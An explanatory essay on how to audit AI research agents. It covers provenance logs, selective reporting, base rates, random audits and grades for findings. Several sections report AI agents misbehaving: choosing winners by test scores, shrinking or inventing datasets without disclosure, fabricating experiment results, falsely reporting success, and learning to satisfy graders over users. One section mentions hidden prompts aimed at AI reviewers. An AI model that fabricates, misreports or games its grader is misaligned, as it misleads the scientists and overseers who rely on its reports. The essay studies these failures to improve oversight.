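Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad question and works for up to 12 hours, analysing data and searching the literature in parallel. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in the agent's final reports links to a paper or to a notebook, a file that shows analysis code with its output.

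Few people would have time to check all of an AI research agent's work, so an auditor picks the statements that matter most and looks for the records behind them.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent meant to test before it had any results |
| Code and prompts | What the agent calculated, and what people told it to do |
| Run logs and seeds | Which code ran, when, on which data and with what output |
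| Discarded attempts | How many other results the agent could have reported |
| Raw data | Whether anyone or anything took a measurement |
| Paper | What the agent claims |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Anyone who has it can usually repeat those choices exactly.

Suppose an agent reports that an additive raises a battery's capacity by 10%. The auditor finds the script that calculated the 10%, reruns it on the saved data and checks that it gives the same number. The saved data should match the battery tester's original recording, and that recording should cover the cells described in the paper. The claim fails this audit if the agent's own code generated the data, or if three of the tested cells are missing from the analysis without explanation.

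A result's provenance record is the chain connecting it to the raw data. An auditor who traces this chain back from the result can find invented or miscalculated numbers, but not analyses the agent left out. To find those, the auditor has to start from the raw data, list every analysis that used it, and check which ones appear in the paper.

The logs should come from the computer that runs the code, and the agent should not be able to edit them, because an agent's own summary of its work is just another claim. The idea of logging everything is older than language models. Ding and colleagues point out that Adam, the robot that studied yeast genes, belonged to a line of machines that stored their hypotheses and the origin of their results in machine-readable form. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) envisage AI keeping a record that links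 each result to the hypothesis that produced it. With such a record, an auditor could easily spot hypotheses whose results never appeared.

Most published systems leave much less than this. Ding and colleagues read the full papers on 24 systems that can run research tasks, and noted what each team had released or disclosed:

| Released or disclosed | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
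| Prompts | 71% |
| How the system selected its results | 67% |
| Seeds or run logs | 38% |
| A method for checking novelty | 38% |

An outsider can therefore read the code of most systems but can seldom see what happened when it ran. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still works, so the share that outsiders could rerun may be lower than 83%.

They also warn that some of these labels are uncertain. A second person relabelled ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released material, but on only 60% of those for novelty checks and for selection. The second person read only the abstracts, which rarely mention such details, so the first person's labels may still be right. Even so, the lower agreement makes the 38% for novelty checks less dependable than the 38% for seeds and logs.

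### One good result out of twenty

Missing records matter most when an agent has made many attempts. Suppose it tests 20 battery additives, none of which does anything. For each one it compares new cells with and without the additive and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the additive has no effect. Scientists often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Each useless additive has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

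1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The agent writes a paper about the best additive, which has a p-value of 0.03, and doesn't mention the other 19. Tracing this result backwards would reveal nothing wrong, because the cells are real, the code is correct, and running it again gives exactly 0.03.

Working forwards from the data, the auditor finds the other 19 comparisons. The relevant question is then how often the best of 20 useless additives would do at least this well:

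1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Chance alone would therefore produce a result this strong about half the time. If the best p-value had been 0.001, the same calculation would give 2%, and the additive would still look promising. Trying 20 additives is good research as long as the paper reports all 20.

The formula assumes that the 20 comparisons are unrelated. If the agent analysed one set of cells in 20 similar ways, the results would tend to rise and fall together, and the chance of a false success would be below 64%, though usually still above 5%. To estimate this chance, the auditor can use a program that randomly reassigns the labels "with additive" and "without additive", runs all 20 analyses and records the lowest p-value, a thousand times over. If 300 of the shuffled datasets produce a p-value as low as the reported one, the chance of a false success that strong is about 30%. This works only if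 the agent has kept the code for the analyses it discarded.

The best remedy is to make new cells with the chosen additive and test them once. If the additive does nothing, it has a 5% chance of passing again.

Agents make this problem worse because extra attempts take them little effort. If an agent tests 100 useless additives, the chance of at least one false success is over 99%. An average Kosmos run includes 166 data-analysis tasks. If each tested a single effect that didn't exist, about eight would come out as significant.

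### Choosing the winner afterwards

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether real systems choose results in this way. It examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. The researchers invented a new problem to make sure that neither system had encountered it before. The systems had to design a program that learns a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

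Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. A program learns from the training data, the researchers use the validation data to choose between versions, and they use the test data once, at the end. If they choose the version with the best test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of how well that version would do on new data.

Luo and colleagues took five attempts from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores when choosing would have picked the same attempts as before.

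| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems were clearly using the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. This is mainly a design flaw, because the component that picks the winner can see the test results. Hiding the test scores until the choice is final would fix it, but a more capable language model might not.

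### Easy tests and altered data

A result can also look good because the comparison is weak. Nearly any method will beat an untuned baseline or score well on an easy problem. Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose problems by offering them 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, with random names to conceal which were easy, and asking them to choose four.

When The AI Scientist v2 could also see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when it could not. A reader who saw only the high scores in its paper could easily overestimate its method. The system probably wasn't choosing easy datasets to make its method look better, because a high previous score is hard to beat.

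In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, Agent Laboratory took datasets from the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. Its choice of how to measure success was similarly arbitrary. When one of two equally good measures came first in the instructions, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but when the other came first, it usually reported both. An auditor who finds no reason for a choice in the logs should try the alternatives and see whether the result holds.

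Luo and colleagues also checked for leaked test data, meaning test data that has influenced training. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set without telling the systems. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the answers.

Neither system had looked at the answers. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% after cutting down the dataset or making up its own, and it sometimes didn't mention this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. For one of those runs, the reason recorded in the logs was speed.

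The trap worked, although it caught something it wasn't designed to catch, and auditors could use similar traps elsewhere. In a laboratory, they might add an empty sample holder to the queue or submit the same powder under two names. If an agent reports a new compound in the empty holder, something is wrong with its work, regardless of what its logs contain.

### Invented results and false citations

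Some agents have reported results from experiments they never ran. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops. They gave ten of them to Claude Code, a programming agent running on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment.

The agent's logs showed that when the code crashed or a component was missing, the agent wrote a script that produced plausible numbers and carried on. It did so even when instructed not to make up results. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to favor output that looks complete, but they did not test this explanation.

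According to the paper's abstract, agents produce such results in 80% of cases, but this means eight of ten tasks that the team picked by hand, not 80% of all 201. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The model is also nearly two years old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents do this. Checking where the numbers came from is still worthwhile because it takes minutes and the failure is serious.

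The bad papers were still well written. On a ten-point scale, AI judges gave papers from three models average scores of 7.4 to 7.75 for clarity but only 3.35 to 4.05 for soundness. Each paper cost $1 to $3 to produce.

False citations are another common worry. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, made-up references have appeared even in papers accepted by leading conferences. A program can quickly check whether a reference exists, but someone usually has to read the cited passage to tell whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

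### Conclusions that go beyond the data

Kosmos provides the best evidence on which kinds of statement tend to be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists in the relevant fields to check them. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to repeat the analysis their own way or find support in the literature.

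| Type of statement | Share confirmed | Number confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. Only 19 statements combined data and literature, so the true share for that type could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths, but it is probably lower than for the other types. These statements usually contain the discovery, so a reader who knew only the overall figure of 79% would trust the main conclusion too much.

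The scientists searched the literature themselves to judge whether each statement was supported. They did not check whether Kosmos had cited the right paper for it, so the literature figure does not measure how often its citations were false.

In one run, Kosmos analyzed data from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. It found that the levels of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had risen. Its results for the 15 most changed chemicals matched the researchers' unpublished analysis almost exactly. Kosmos then concluded that the cells were recycling old nucleotides, not making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues say the conclusion about new nucleotides can't be definitive, because the data recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it. An auditor who only reran the code would have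 missed this problem, since the calculations were correct.

More recent agents also misinterpret their own experiments. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited their output length so severely that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The data were real and the records were complete, so finding the mistake required someone to look at the failed runs and ask why they had stopped.

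In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), so work from newer models still needs this kind of scrutiny. An auditor should find out how many attempts the agent made and whether it looked for an ordinary explanation of a surprising result.

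### Whether AI systems can do the checking

An audit of this kind takes hours of expert time. Luo and colleagues tested whether another AI system could do it instead. For each of four flaws, they used 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Some flaws had arisen naturally. Others, such as leaked test data, were too rare, so the researchers planted them in the code and altered the logs to match. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each project had the flaw, a question that guessing would answer correctly half the time.

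| Flaw | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | With logs and code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test problem | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80% |
| Misused measure of success | 49% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70% |
| All four | 51% | 74% |

Given only the paper, the model did no better than chance. This is probably due in part to the papers themselves, since a paper with a hidden flaw can read exactly like one without it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper from an AI system, and their experiment strongly supports this.

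Even with the logs, the model missed 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only one project in ten had a particular flaw, fewer than a quarter of the model's warnings would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, cheap model from 2025, and a stronger model might do much better. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score on them could overstate how well a checker works in practice.

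Chen and colleagues tested their AI reviewer differently, by comparing its scores with those of ten experienced human reviewers. The AI's scores differed from a person's by about as much as two people's scores differed from each other. That is encouraging if the aim is to imitate peer review, but it is weak evidence that the AI's verdicts are right, because the human reviewers were not a reliable standard. They mostly read the papers, while the AI could also inspect the code and detected more of the invented results. Planted errors are a better test of a checker because the researchers know the right answer.

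Ratings of research ideas have a similar weakness. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which experts, without knowing who wrote what, rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. The high ratings did not hold up in a follow-up study where the ideas were carried out.

AI systems can sometimes reproduce a result as well as review it. In the mouse study, for example, Kosmos started from the original data and wrote its own analysis. This is more useful than rerunning the researchers' code because it would probably have exposed a coding error. Mitchener and colleagues report three such cases, in which Kosmos reproduced existing findings that it had not read during the run. They chose which runs to present, however, so the cases don't provide a success rate. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues are more pessimistic, reporting that agents in some settings have been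 less accurate than random guessing on reproducibility benchmarks.

Auditors can reasonably use AI checkers today to look for problems that a person can then confirm. A specific complaint, such as "line 212 trains on the test set", takes minutes to verify. A verdict of "no problems found" can't be verified that way, and nobody should rely on it unless the checker has a good record of finding planted errors in similar work.

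### Errors that maker and checker share

Because language models share blind spots, an AI checker may miss the same mistakes that the agent made. It may also favour its own work. In MLR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both graded the experiments that Claude Code had run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude gave significantly higher scores than Gemini. This hints at favouritism, but Claude may simply be a more generous marker. Having both models grade experiments by Gemini as well would test this.

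Using another company's model as the checker helps, but probably not enough, since companies train their models on much of the same text. Giving the checker evidence that doesn't pass through a model's judgement is more effective.

Different data can provide such evidence. If the agent found an effect in last year's battery cells, the checker can look for it in this year's. An unusual batch of electrolyte that misled the agent will not affect the new cells, even if the agent and the checker are similar models.

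The checker can also test the agent's procedure by shuffling the labels in the training and test data, so that there is nothing to learn, and running the whole procedure again. A sound procedure should do no better than chance. If the test data are leaking into the training, the program can memorise the shuffled answers and will still appear to succeed. This score doesn't depend on whether the checker finds the paper convincing.

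The strongest evidence for a claim about the physical world is usually a new measurement. The charge a battery holds, for example, doesn't depend on what two language models believe about it. But someone still has to interpret the measurement, and shared assumptions can return at that step, as A-Lab's X-ray patterns showed.

Few systems use measurements in this way while they work. Nine of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined were supposed to feed their results back into the next step. Only one, a materials platform called CAMEO, used outside measurements to decide what to try next, and it was built before agents used language models. Seven others relied on signals such as their own scores, and the team behind the ninth had released no evidence of how its feedback worked. An agent that uses its own score to choose its next step can repeat an early mistake many times before anyone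 outside sees a result.

### When the agent has learned to satisfy its grader

All the checks so far would work fairly well on an honest laboratory, because its mistakes don't depend on how they will be checked. If a check catches 90% of such errors in a trial, it should catch about 90% of later ones.

An agent may not behave like this, because developers train it partly by rewarding output that a grader scores highly. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. This training discourages only the errors that the grader detects, and an undetected error may even raise the score.

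Suppose a grader catches coding errors but not selective reporting. Among 100 flawed papers from honest laboratories, 90 contain coding errors and 10 report selectively, so the grader catches 90%. Developers then use it to train an agent. The agent makes far fewer coding errors, but it reports selectively more often because striking results score well. It now produces 50 flawed papers, 5 with coding errors and 45 with selective reporting, so the grader catches only 10%. Although there are half as many flawed papers, the grader misses 45 instead of 10.

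*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader.

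This is direct evidence that training can make a model prioritize its grader's approval over what people want. But it comes from one training run and depends on beliefs that the researchers had put in the model, so it doesn't show how often a released model would act this way in real research. Users' impressions are weaker evidence of the same problem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not match what the user intended.

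Some failures that look like cheating do not come from this kind of training. Luo and colleagues found no sign that their two systems had deliberately chosen flattering measures, and The AI Scientist v2 favoured high test scores because its designers had let it see them. The cause hardly matters to someone reading a single paper, but it matters a great deal to anyone designing a check, because a careless agent will fail the same check repeatedly, while an agent that has trained against the check may have learned to pass it without becoming more accurate.

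AI reviewers add another weakness because the text they review can influence them directly. Luo and colleagues cite reports that human researchers have hidden messages in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems, and that this works quite well. They did not test whether research agents do the same. An auditor can guard against this by removing hidden text and giving the AI reviewer the code and data separately from the paper's argument.

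The main precaution is to keep some checks out of the agent's training. If developers train the next version on an auditor's findings, they should expect the same audit to become less informative and prepare a new one. They can measure this loss by comparing how often the agent passes familiar and unfamiliar checks of similar difficulty. If an agent passes 95% of the checks it trained on but only 60% of those it has not seen, it has partly learned the checks themselves, and the 60% is the better guide to how far to trust its next paper.

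## Choosing what to check when claims outnumber checks

An expert may need hours to audit one paper, and many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, done for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of the respondents, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

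These are the scientists' impressions, not counts of hypotheses. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu said in an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the team had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses. A backlog of poor ideas would matter much less. But checking does take time, and 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

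Some teams stop checking. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams used AI assistants under time pressure and logged 33 interactions. They accepted one output and recorded no decision on 27, although in some of those cases people may just have stopped filling in the log.

More laboratories would help, but Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that cells still need time to grow. So someone has to choose which claims to test.

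### What a pass is worth

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 battery additives. Fifty of them raise a battery's capacity by 10 mAh/g, and the other 950 do nothing. The base rate, the share of candidates that work in the full set before any testing, is 5%.

A laboratory makes a few cells with and without each additive and passes any additive with a measured gain of at least 6 mAh/g. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 4.7 mAh/g, about 80% of the real additives and about 10% of the useless ones pass. The 10% is the test's false-positive rate.

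| Stage | Real | Useless | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Passed one test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Passed a second, independent test | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Passed a second test that half of the 95 also fool | 32 | 47.5 | 40% |

For additives that have passed a test, the last column is the positive predictive value, which is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. Only 10% of the useless additives pass the first test, but those make up 70% of the passes because there were so many useless additives to begin with.

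In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) popularized the argument that a finding is less likely to be true when researchers test more relationships and select them less carefully beforehand. An agent that proposes thousands of candidates can easily create those conditions.

The same arithmetic applies to predicted crystals. In the benchmark that Riebesell and colleagues describe, the model eSEN-30M-MP approved 86% of the stable crystals and 3.8% of the unstable ones. About 15% of the crystals were stable, so 80% of its approvals were correct. If only 1% of a new batch were stable, just 19% of the model's approvals would be correct at the same error rates.

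Nobody knows the base rate of a new batch in advance, but the share that passes a test gives a clue. In the additive example, 13.5% pass, so

base rate = (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%

This estimate is sensitive to the test's false-positive rate. If the test passed 12% of useless additives, the same 13.5% pass rate would imply a base rate of only about 2%.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, object that Ioannidis's model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply*, answers that his equations work with any threshold for significance. The threshold matters a great deal here, because about eight additives would show a measured gain above 15 mAh/g, and seven of those would be real. A checker who records only "pass" could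 not tell which additives these were.

The model also divides claims into true and false. This works better for whether a crystal exists than for how much an additive helps, since the benefits of real additives would vary.

### When two tests share an error

A second test is valuable if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the odds that a proposed additive works start at 1 to 19, a probability of 5%, and additives that work are eight times as likely to pass each test as those that don't. Each independent pass then multiplies the odds by eight, so they rise to 8 to 19 after one pass and 64 to 19 after two, a probability of 77%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) recommend replication for this reason in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*.

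Suppose an impurity in the laboratory's jars caused the apparent gain from half of the 95 useless additives. New cells made from the same jars will show the same gain. A real additive is then only 1.6 times as likely as one of the 95 to pass again, so retesting raises the share that are real only from 30% to 40%.

A third test from the same jars would make matters worse. It would reject a fifth of the remaining real additives but none of the contaminated ones, so the share would fall to about 35%. Nor would more precise measurements solve the problem. Ioannidis's reply gives the highest positive predictive value that a study can reach once random errors have disappeared:

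maximum = 1 − u / (R + u)

Here R is the ratio of real to useless candidates, and u is the share of useless candidates that pass because of bias. With R = 50/950 and u = 47.5/950, the maximum is 51%. Buying fresh additives from another supplier would help more than making a thousand extra cells from the old jars.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which generative AI makes false results look exactly as convincing as true ones. Looking convincing is then no evidence that a result is true, and the share of convincing results that are true equals the base rate. A checker who relies on how persuasive a paper is, or on a model that shares the agent's blind spots, may be close to this situation.

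### Why the top candidates disappoint

The 135 additives that pass the first test have an average measured gain of about 9 mAh/g, but their true average is only 3 because 95 of them do nothing. The measured average is too high because the test selects additives whose measurement errors happened to be positive.

The top of the list has the same problem. Every real additive adds 10 mAh/g, but the luckiest of the 50 will typically measure about 21, and the luckiest useless one about 15. With a hundred times as many candidates, the luckiest useless one would also measure about 21, because a larger search creates more chances for a lucky measurement.

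Ranking is still worthwhile because the top-scoring additive in this example very likely works, but it isn't as good as its score suggests. A model's predicted scores have the same problem, since the top candidates tend to be those whose quality the model has overestimated.

A fresh measurement corrects this. If the laboratory makes new cells with all 135 additives, their average gain should fall to about 3 mAh/g, and the top additive's gain to about 10 mAh/g. The laboratory should use the first measurement to choose and report only the second, because averaging the two would keep half of the exaggeration. Picking a new winner from the second round and reporting its gain from that round would bring the bias back. Remeasuring removes only the exaggeration caused by luck, so new cells made from contaminated jars would still give misleading results.

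### Random audits

Testing the best candidates is a good way to find discoveries, but it doesn't reveal how many of an agent's claims are wrong. A random audit can. The auditor waits until the batch is final, draws claims at random and checks each one thoroughly. If 5% of a large batch were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 claims without an error would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

So 59 clean checks give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the batch, unless the batch is small. It depends heavily on how low an error rate the auditor wants to establish:

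| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if none finds an error | Checks needed if one finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor should fix the number of checks beforehand, because adding more after finding an error gives a bad batch another chance to pass. The checks also have to be reliable. If they detect only 80% of errors, 59 clean results show only that the error rate is below about 6%.

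Checking the 59 most promising claims would not support the same statement. The crystal model EquiformerV2 + DeNS, for example, was right 97% of the time at the top of its ranking but 77% overall. An auditor who checked 59 crystals from the top group would find no errors about one time in six, compared with about one time in five million for 59 crystals drawn from the whole list.

An important claim needs its own check, because even a properly random audit is weak evidence about any single claim. A batch of 1,000 claims with an error rate of 4% contains 40 mistakes, and the main discovery could be one of them. It may even be more likely than average to be wrong, as Kosmos's main conclusions seem to have been.

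Padding a document with trivial claims can also make an audit less informative. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of claims in an AI-written document. Suppose a document contains three false claims and the reviewer checks ten claims at random. If the document has 20 claims, the chance of missing all three errors is about 11%. If the AI adds 80 true but trivial claims, the chance rises to about 73%.

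A clean result means less when a report is padded. If half of all reports had three errors and the rest had none, 90% of the short reports that passed would be error-free, compared with 58% of the padded ones. Bańka and Chudziak found the same pattern in experiments on two fact-checking datasets. A reviewer can avoid the problem by listing the claims that matter before drawing the sample.

### Spending a limited budget

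It makes sense to start with cheap tests that can rule out a claim. Suppose looking up an additive's chemistry costs $1 and a cell test costs $200. If the lookups eliminate 400 of the useless additives, the laboratory spends $1,000 to save $80,000 on cell tests. The base rate among the remaining additives also rises from 5% to 8%, so 42% of those that pass the cell test are real, up from 30%.

The laboratory can rank several tests by dividing each test's cost by the share of candidates it eliminates, then run the one with the lowest result first. This works only for tests that rarely eliminate a real additive. Two rounds of cell tests wrongly eliminate 18 of the 50 real additives, so failing a weak test should move a candidate down the queue instead of removing it.

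After the cheap tests, spending should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely the check is to change a decision. Suppose a company is considering an additive that has passed two independent tests, so it has a 77% chance of being real. A new production line would earn $5 million if the additive works and lose $10 million if it doesn't. Going ahead now is worth about $1.55 million on average. Running a third independent test and going ahead only after a pass is worth about $2.85 million:

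0.77 × 0.8 × $5 million − 0.23 × 0.1 × $10 million ≈ $2.85 million

The company should therefore be willing to pay up to $1.3 million for the test. If it were only planning a $5,000 follow-up experiment, a mistake would cost $1,150 on average, and a $20,000 test would be a waste of money. The test would also be worthless if the company meant to build the line whatever the result.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes a slightly different rule, under which agents weigh a candidate's plausibility, the resources needed to test it and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. This is sensible for exploring a subject, but a checker with a queue can postpone a very uncertain claim if nobody plans to act on it.

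Some checks should cover conditions that no model gives a reason to test. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) shows that testing where the leading theories disagree, as researchers often do, can miss an effect that all the theories leave out. In the paper's simulated system, several smooth curves agreed across a gap in the data that hid a narrow peak. When the AI model Sonnet 5.5 took measurements at three or more positions across the relevant range, it found the correct law in all ten trials. The paper recommends spreading early experiments widely and then concentrating on anything odd.

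Scientists can also reduce the work of checking by asking questions whose answers are quick to test. *No. 027* (Torres, 2026) describes twelve open problems in biology whose proposers required that a standard laboratory be able to check any answer within days or weeks. People may then neglect important questions whose answers take longer to check. About half of the scientists in the backlog survey said AI already encouraged them to choose safer projects.

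### Releasing candidates as leads

A company that cannot check all its candidates could publish the rest. Another laboratory may have the right equipment or already have a sample, and a chemist can search a list such as GNoME's for compounds that are easy to make. Unchecked suggestions are sometimes very good. Google DeepMind describes a search for existing drugs to treat liver scarring in which Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidates and the company's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. The result is encouraging, but it covers only five drugs, and the company selected the example.

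The argument against release is that it passes the work of checking to other people. Anyone who picked additives at random from the original list would have to try 20, on average, to find a real one. If ten laboratories all started at the top of the same ranking, they would repeat one another's work. Laboratories may also ignore the list. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments are expensive and that scientists are unlikely to test AI-generated hypotheses without good reason to expect a result. Unchecked entries can also end up in databases, where later searches may return them as known materials.

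On balance, releasing the list is worthwhile if it comes with a measured hit rate. The company could check a random sample of 59 candidates, or more if real ones are rare, and publish the share that held up. It should also say which tests the unchecked candidates have passed, and list them separately from confirmed results. A list with a 5% hit rate can be useful to someone with a quick test if they know the rate.

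The release should also list the candidates that failed. In the additive example, 865 candidates fail the first test. Another laboratory with that list could skip them all and miss only 10 real ones.

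## Deciding when a finding may be relied on, and withdrawing it

Sharing a list of unchecked candidates is safe only if everyone who uses it can see that nobody has checked them. Scientific papers often don't make clear which claims have stronger evidence than others. A-Lab's original paper gave a single total of 41 compounds, although the X-ray evidence was much better for some than for others. If each claim had a status that changed as evidence came in, people and AI systems could see how far to trust it.

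### Four grades

Four grades would cover most findings from an AI research agent.

| Status | Evidence needed | Who may grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | An exact statement of the claim, the raw data, the logs and the number of attempts | The team running the agent |
| Internally checked | Someone has traced the result to its data, reproduced it, tested ordinary explanations and searched for earlier reports | A named person in the organisation who did not work on the project |
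| Independently replicated | A new experiment meets a criterion fixed in advance, and at least one test does not share the original's likely errors | The outside group that did the work |
| Cleared for use | The claim holds under the conditions of one particular use, and there is a plan for withdrawing it | Whoever answers for the harm if the claim is wrong, such as a regulator or a company's chief engineer |

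Each claim in a paper needs its own status. For A-Lab's magnesium nickel oxide, the claimed composition would probably have passed an internal check, but the claim that the metals were ordered would have failed one. Of GNoME's 381,000 stable structures, the 736 that matched other researchers' entries would have been classed as having outside support and the rest as candidates.

Anyone can run a formal proof of a theorem through a checker, so no new experiment is needed. The outside group's main job is then to confirm that the formal statement matches the question, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis.

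An agent should not be able to raise the status of its own claims. Ding and colleagues describe a study called EviBound, in which an agent guided only by written instructions reported success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the results passed verification. The agent's reports matched the verified results only when the researchers built checks into the system.

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what someone plans to do with it. A chemist choosing next week's experiment can reasonably rely on a candidate, because a mistake would waste only a few days. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues apply a similar principle to AI agents, arguing that an agent's freedom to act should match the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and should grow only as auditable evidence of its reliability builds up. They would also check the agent's model of the world against measurements it doesn't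 control before any action with serious consequences.

### One finding, from candidate to withdrawal

Suppose an agent runs a robotic laboratory that tests ways to make concrete harden faster in cold weather. It tries 60 additives and reports that one salt raises the concrete's strength from 4 to 6 megapascals after a day at 5 °C. The team publishes this as a candidate finding, along with the results for the other 59 additives.

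An engineer from another department checks the logs and notices that every sample containing the salt sat on the top shelf of the curing chamber, which was 3 °C warmer than the other shelves. Warmth also makes concrete harden faster. The engineer has the robot repeat the test with samples placed at random, and the strength is 5.2 megapascals. The claim is now internally checked, with a gain of 30%.

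Two outside laboratories then make their own concrete. One finds a gain of 28%. The other uses a different type of cement and finds 4%, which is within its measurement error. The finding's status becomes "independently replicated" for the first type of cement only.

A road authority tests the salt through a winter of freezing and thawing and clears it for paving slabs but not for bridges. The salt contains chloride, which corrodes the steel inside reinforced concrete. Calcium chloride, another salt that speeds up hardening, has caused the same problem. The authority's refusal doesn't mean the finding is false, because replication showed only that the salt makes concrete harden faster.

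A year later a chemist discovers that the salt contains an impurity known to speed up hardening, and that the pure salt does nothing. Both outside laboratories had ordered their own salt, but only one company sold it, so their tests repeated the original error. The team withdraws the claim that the salt speeds up hardening, though the evidence still supports the claim that this company's product does. The slabs are as sound as before, but the road authority has to rewrite its approval to name the product, since a purer version wouldn't work.

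The team also has to tell everyone who relied on the original claim. By then the claim might have been used in two papers, a database of concrete recipes and another agent's search for similar salts. The team can do this only if the claim's record lists who has used it.

### Existing proposals

The roadmap by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in July 2026, proposes four new milestones on trust and governance.

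| Milestone | What it calls for | Target |
|---|---|---|
| M15 | Verification and validation throughout an experiment | First year |
| M16 | A benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency | First year |
| M17 | Screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment | First year |
| M18 | Identities and governance for agents that work across institutions | Second year |

M15 distinguishes verification, which means checking that the agent carried out the work correctly, from validation, which means checking that the result matches physical reality. A-Lab's robots mixed and heated the powders as planned, but the conclusions about many of the products failed validation. The roadmap calls for an auditable record of each run, including the plan, the versions of the data and models, and every human approval.

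M16 would measure how much results vary from run to run. The roadmap also proposes that benchmarks report the resources and effort involved, such as the energy used per validated experiment and the extra work that verification takes. These figures would help settle arguments about whether checking takes too many resources or too much effort.

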